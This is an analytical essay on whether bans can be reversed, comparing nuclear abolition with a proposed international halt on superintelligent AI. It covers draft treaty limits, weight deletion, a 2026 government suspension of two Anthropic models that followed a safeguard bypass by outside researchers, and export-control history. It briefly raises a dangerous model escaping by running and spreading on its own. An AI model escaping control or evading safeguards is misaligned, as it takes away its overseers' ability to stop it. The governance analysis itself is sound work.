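Schelling's conclusion depends most on the claim that the first few weapons would bring victory. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Bollfrass disputes this using the writer Ward Wilson's argument that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. A small number of nuclear weapons is poorly suited to defeating armies.

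This only partly answers Schelling, who expected the leader to target its rival's nuclear facilities. A few bombs might be enough to destroy them, and the leader could then build more without competition.

Schelling's essay contains some of the best evidence against his argument. It lists wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons, including Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them, and the nuclear powers lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The United States also had the world's only nuclear weapons in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Schell (2008), in *A Powerful Peace*, seems right to call the danger that a lone cheat could bully the world "greatly exaggerated".

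But in most of these wars the nuclear power was not fighting for survival, and its enemy was not about to build a bomb. The Second World War, when the United States used both of the bombs it had ready, comes closer to the case that worried Schelling. A few weapons are probably decisive much less often than he assumed, but panicked governments may act on the possibility that they would be.

Müller mainly objects that Schelling imagines removing the weapons but leaving the rest of the world unchanged. Governments that thought a major war likely would never agree to abolition. They would stop at 50, 100 or several hundred weapons. To reach zero, they would first have to settle their worst disputes and spend years inspecting each other's arsenals, and by then they would have less reason to panic.

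This is convincing about the day the last weapon disappears, but relations can get worse afterwards. Finland thought in 2012 that it could do without landmines, but had changed its mind by 2025. A treaty that is safe only while its members get on well protects them least in the crisis Schelling had in mind. Schell, in *The Power of Abolition*, asked whether abolition is possible only for nations living in harmony or can include "rivals, even enemies". Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, also put politics before weapons, but they describe a world without nuclear weapons as "disarmed competition", which assumes that rivalry would continue.

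### Rules for rearming

If relations may turn bad again, governments could agree in advance on how to rearm. Schelling mentioned a version of this, in which rivals facing a crisis would quickly negotiate a "rearmament agreement" and build small arsenals under inspection. O'Hanlon (2010), in *Thinking About Global Zero*, would write the rules into the abolition treaty from the start. He supports abolition only if countries keep the legal and practical ability to reverse it, and proposes that:

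- the treaty let members rebuild if another member violates it, and perhaps if a country develops an extremely lethal pathogen
- a member that suspects a violation be able to take its intelligence to the UN Security Council before anyone has finished a bomb
- the United States keep dormant facilities and plans for reassembling a team of experts, so that it could make a modest number of warheads within months
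- the United States declare that it may rebuild in self-defence even if the Security Council disagrees.

O'Hanlon would not let countries keep bomb material ready for use, because that would keep nuclear weapons too central to military planning. He also wants to reassure allies such as Japan, which might build their own weapons if they thought the United States could no longer protect them.

Agreed rules could make a response faster and more predictable, which would shorten a cheat's lead. But a debate in the Security Council takes time, and Russia or China could veto action against itself. The declared right to go ahead anyway would let the United States rearm despite a delay or veto, but other countries could claim the same right. O'Hanlon would also accept strong suspicion without hard evidence as grounds for rearming. A government looking for an excuse could probably find one under that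 standard, and its rivals would know this. His rules would work better with narrower triggers and inspectors whom all sides trusted.

### Decisive weapons and ordinary products

Schelling's argument shows that the ability to rebuild can make a ban on nuclear weapons unstable if a short lead is decisive and governments cannot count on detecting a cheat and catching up in time. It does not prove that a ban must collapse. Under those conditions, even countries that would all prefer the ban to continue may break it out of fear. Schell's answer works when detection is fast, restart times are similar, and the capacity to rebuild can survive an attack. Ford gives good reasons to doubt that real countries could meet all three conditions.

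A ban on a less powerful weapon can fail without either side rushing to strike first. The INF Treaty collapsed despite the threat of a matching response, but neither the United States nor Russia attacked the other's missile factories. Both still had large nuclear arsenals, so a lead in one kind of missile could not decide a war.

Being first matters even less with ordinary products. The breweries that sold beer on the first legal day in 1933 won some customers, but their head start did not let them stop hundreds of others from opening that year. When Chinese companies made CFC-11 illegally, no other government had to start making it in self-defence. Cheats can still undercut honest firms, and enough cheating may weaken a ban. But a company that loses sales for six months can win them back later, so it has no reason to break the ban merely because another company might break it first.

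## What would remain of advanced AI under a ban

A few months' lead matters little to a brewer and a great deal to a nuclear power, and some researchers think it could matter even more to a developer of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because they fear it could cause human extinction. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that argues for such a halt. AI researchers disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey that the proposal cites, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

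If the danger is real, restart time matters for AI the way Schelling thought it mattered for the bomb. Restart time depends on trained models, chips, chip factories, methods and skilled people, which would age at very different rates.

### Model weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of the top open models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts their size at around one terabyte, so a portable hard drive could hold them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

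A model's weights can be copied exactly and run without the people who trained them, unlike a bomb designer's tacit knowledge. Nobody fully understands why a large model produces the outputs it does, but a copy of the file contains everything that matters, so the copy cannot lose a vital ingredient as the new Fogbank did.

A stored model still needs chips and working software to run. It would contain no information about events after its training, and programmers might have to adapt it to newer machines. It also doesn't give its owner the ability to train a better one. But preserving a model on a hard drive costs far less than mothballing a factory.

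Nobody can yet prove to another country that a model has been deleted. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Inspectors could check South Africa's uranium against its plant's records because a kilogram of uranium can only be in one place, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

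If a government ordered a company to delete a model and the company obeyed, rival governments might still have no good reason to believe the model was gone. They would instead have to watch the chips that could run it. This is much harder than watching for large training runs, so Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Chips and chip factories

AI chips wear out. If 5% failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years (0.95¹⁰). Owners often replace chips long before they fail because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but the old chips can still do every calculation they could when new.

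Most proposals for a halt would keep the chips in use. Scher and colleagues would let companies go on running existing models (inference). This exempt use is very close to training, since it can use the same chips, buildings and power supplies, and its income would pay for their upkeep. A near-beer brewery could make real beer again by leaving out one step, and a data centre could return to training mainly by loading different software.

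Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips stayed in place, other governments would have much less time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and doubt that governments would agree to anything harsher.

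Chip factories would be the slowest part to replace. A handful of plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, according to Barnett. If those factories closed and their staff dispersed, advanced AI might not return for a long time.

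A ban on AI chips alone probably would not close the factories that make them, because the same companies make advanced processors for phones and ordinary computers. Factory workers would stay in practice as long as people bought new phones.

### Methods and skills

Published methods would survive a ban almost intact, because thousands of people already have copies of the papers and code. Companies keep some of their best methods secret, but secrecy has often failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project, and concludes that important AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

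Researchers' skill is the part of AI most like bomb design. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to stop. Some of what these people know is tacit, such as how to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips for months. If nobody did such runs for twenty years, the forgetting equation for shipyards and aircraft factories would also apply to this skill, though the rate is unknown.

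Expertise would fade more slowly because companies running existing models would still employ engineers who understand them, and because the agreement would allow narrow AI such as self-driving cars. AI models can also do some AI research, so a capable model kept in storage, unlike a stored missile or centrifuge, could later supply some of the skill its makers had lost. Nobody knows how much it could supply after a long gap, since no one has tried to restart a field this way.

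### A draft agreement to halt AI

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would lead. Like Finke's agreement, it limits training compute. It also limits chips, counted in terms of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
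| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect | Prohibited |
| Running existing models | Permitted |

The best models already exceeded the upper limit on training computation when the proposal appeared. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had taken about 4×10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would not affect small companies and universities.

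Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would have physical access to the chips being monitored. Governments would check on research by interviewing the people able to do it. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

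The draft treaty is meant to cover every country because a narrower halt would not last. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They propose export controls and sanctions against countries that do not join, and would allow stronger action to disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence.

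Like Finke, Scher and colleagues consider how the agreement should end. Governments might lift it once AI safety research had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that its methods worked, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. These conditions would be hard to meet, and they expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

### How better methods weaken a limit

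A limit on training compute gets weaker as methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. After *n* years, a model that now takes *C* operations would take

*C* / 3ⁿ

If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the draft limit, would take about 4×10²³ after five years. Anyone with approval for a medium-sized run could then train it legally.

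Training advanced AI in secret would also become possible. If each H100 does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would need about 500 years to do 10²⁶ operations, but only about two years to do 4×10²³. To keep the same protection, governments would have to divide the chip limit by three every year, and by the third year it would be less than one chip. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

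Barnett cites other estimates of the yearly saving, up to sixtyfold. The table compares the lowest and highest values in that range with one in between.

| Yearly saving | Operations needed after 5 years | Time until the model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4×10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.3×10¹⁷ | 1.1 years |

The highest estimate should not be extended very far, as the last row shows, since one H100 could do 1.3×10¹⁷ operations in under six minutes. But even a single year at that rate would bring a 10²⁶ model almost within the limit. Some advances are also more sudden than the average rates suggest. One study that Scher and colleagues cite found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

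If research stopped completely, the model would still need 10²⁶ operations after five years, and the limit would be as strong as on the first day. In practice, some research would continue in secret or be labeled as permitted work. If it cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 1.2 a year, the model would take about 25 years to fit under the limit. Research restrictions therefore do not have to be perfect to be useful, but they would probably have to be fairly strict. A ban on large training runs alone might be effective for only a few years.

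Scher and colleagues admit that stopping research is also the most objectionable part of the plan. They call restricting research normally a bad idea, and defend it here only because AI improves through both more computing power and better methods. If a ban limited only one, AI could still improve through the other.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, asks whether governments could still impose such a halt if they waited. He assumes a similar regime, with a limit on training, restrictions on research, and AI chips kept in data centres that foreign inspectors can monitor. He lists 15 developments that could make such a halt much more costly or even impossible, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

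| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | Governments cannot find existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| **Training limits** | Methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less computing | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
| **Dangerous models** | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one that can run and spread on its own gets out | | |
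| **Politics** | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

The ratings reflect how each part changes over time. All five entries in the first column concern models or methods, which people can copy. Chips are physical objects that governments could in principle find again, and governments can reverse their decisions about inspections. Training across small clusters fits the pattern less well, since nobody can unpublish its methods. Barnett may have rated it as merely difficult because governments could respond by lowering the chip limit, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or looking for suspicious internet traffic.

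These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he says nobody knows where the points of no return lie. He recommends that governments prepare early by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the ability to impose a halt an "Off Switch", and argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want that ability.

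What would remain under a ban largely depends on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. He would let people keep using existing models because he assumes that none of them meets this definition, but that assumption is getting harder to defend. Anthropic, an American AI company, says its Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Barnett notes that companies are racing to automate AI research. If a dangerous model already exists, a halt on training would come too late, and governments would have to monitor the small clusters that could run it.

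### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026 the US government forced two advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of service. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

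Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the shutdown took only hours and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

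The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which weaker models from several companies could also find. Each side had an interest in its own version. Researchers at a Commerce Department testing centre later agreed with Anthropic that its old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

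The suspension stopped access to the two models but little else. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The weights of the two suspended models remained on the company's servers, because customers send questions to a hosted model and never receive the file. Anthropic also kept working on Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that during the suspension the company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

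On 26 June the government let certain American organisations use Mythos again. The commerce secretary's letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The ban had lasted less than three weeks, and Fable was available again the next day.

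Fable returned faster than legal beer did in 1933, since nobody had to make anything. But it was an easy case, because Anthropic expected to resolve the dispute soon and so had good reason to keep its staff and servers ready. After a ten-year ban, the weights would work as well as before, but the company might have found other uses for the chips or gone out of business.

Hosting also made the ban easy to enforce, since one company could switch off every copy in use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights. A similar letter about a published model could at most have stopped the developer from distributing it further.

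The power to switch models off outlasted the order. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the episode turned the government's "voluntary framework" for testing new models into a licensing system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, notes that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it let companies share models with foreign governments.

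### What Cold War export controls could not stop

Sceptics of a quick restart can point out that weights are only one part of AI. Training a new model takes rare skills and chips from a very concentrated supply chain, so a country that broke a ban might know the methods and still be unable to train one. The Soviet Union is a good test of this argument because it spent decades trying to use technology that other countries would not sell it.

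From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, finds that much of the restricted technology still reached the Soviet bloc. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were stealing foreign technology. A Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet navy machine tools that made its submarines quieter. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The department wanted stricter controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the losses, but it drew on documents that a KGB defector had supplied.

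According to the study, the Soviet Union still fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it had acquired. Factories had little reason to take risks with new equipment. In one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say which way to turn the valve and how many times. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to something better.

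This supports the sceptics, since stealing machines did not provide the skill to use them well. But two features of an AI ban would help a country that cheated. Soviet engineers were copying technology that kept advancing, whereas a successful halt would stop the leading models from improving and give everyone else time to catch up. And a stolen model takes far less skill to run than a stolen chip factory. The study also finds that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

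CoCom's rules also changed over time, and similar changes could affect an AI agreement. Officials kept adding products to the list, partly because so many had both civilian and military uses. They also granted thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, when East-West relations were friendlier, and when one member asked for more, others did too. A ban on dangerous AI research might also expand as researchers found new routes around it, and a longer list of forbidden topics would be harder to enforce.

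Concentrated chip supply is a stronger obstacle to cheating than rare skill, at least for now, because a government can count the chips leaving a few factories more easily than it can tell what a few thousand researchers are thinking about. But counting new chips does not account for those already sold, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile them. A country with a hidden stockpile could restart development without newly made chips.

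### Would progress jump after a pause?

A common argument against pausing AI is that progress would leap forward when the pause ended. If companies kept buying chips and researchers kept improving their methods, the first large training run after the pause could use all the added chips and better methods at once. People would then face a much more capable model without a chance to learn from the models that would have come in between.

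The size of the jump would depend on what the pause forbids. Suppose the pause lasts five years, methods improve threefold each year unless research stops, and the computing power available for one training run also triples each year unless governments freeze it. The table shows how much larger the first run after the pause could be than the last run before it, counting better methods as extra computing power.

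| | Research continues | Research stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power keeps growing** | 59,000 times | 243 times |
| **Computing power frozen** | 243 times | No change |

A pause that forbids only large training runs could end with an enormous jump, while one that also stops research and the growth of computing power need not cause any. Even after the looser pause, the jump would probably be smaller than this suggests. Investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for large runs, and researchers could not test their ideas at full scale. Engineers would also have to relearn how to manage such runs.

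In this example, five years of uninterrupted progress would produce the same 59,000-fold increase in many smaller steps, so the jump would not by itself take AI beyond the level it would have reached without a pause. The pause would have delayed most of the danger by up to five years and then concentrated it. Governments could spread the danger out by raising the limit gradually, though companies with idle chips would press them to raise it faster.

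Heninger of AI Impacts looked for jumps of this kind after pauses in other technologies and found no clear example. The bans in earlier sections did not end in one either. American brewing recovered slowly after Prohibition, and the hemp boom soon collapsed. This is weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have depended on an input that improves as quickly as computer chips. Barley and hemp seed, for example, did not become hundreds of times cheaper while the bans were in force.

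Scher and colleagues want a pause to allow time for research on keeping AI under human control and for dealing with mass unemployment and concentrated power. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Some AI companies have hoped to move faster by having AI systems do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, since the early systems might not be trustworthy and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

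A pause could also be wasted. Safety researchers would have no stronger models to study, and governments might lose interest once the danger seemed less urgent. The extra years would also be much less useful if everyone spent them preparing for the restart, so a government that expects to need the time has good reason to restrict chips and research as well as training.
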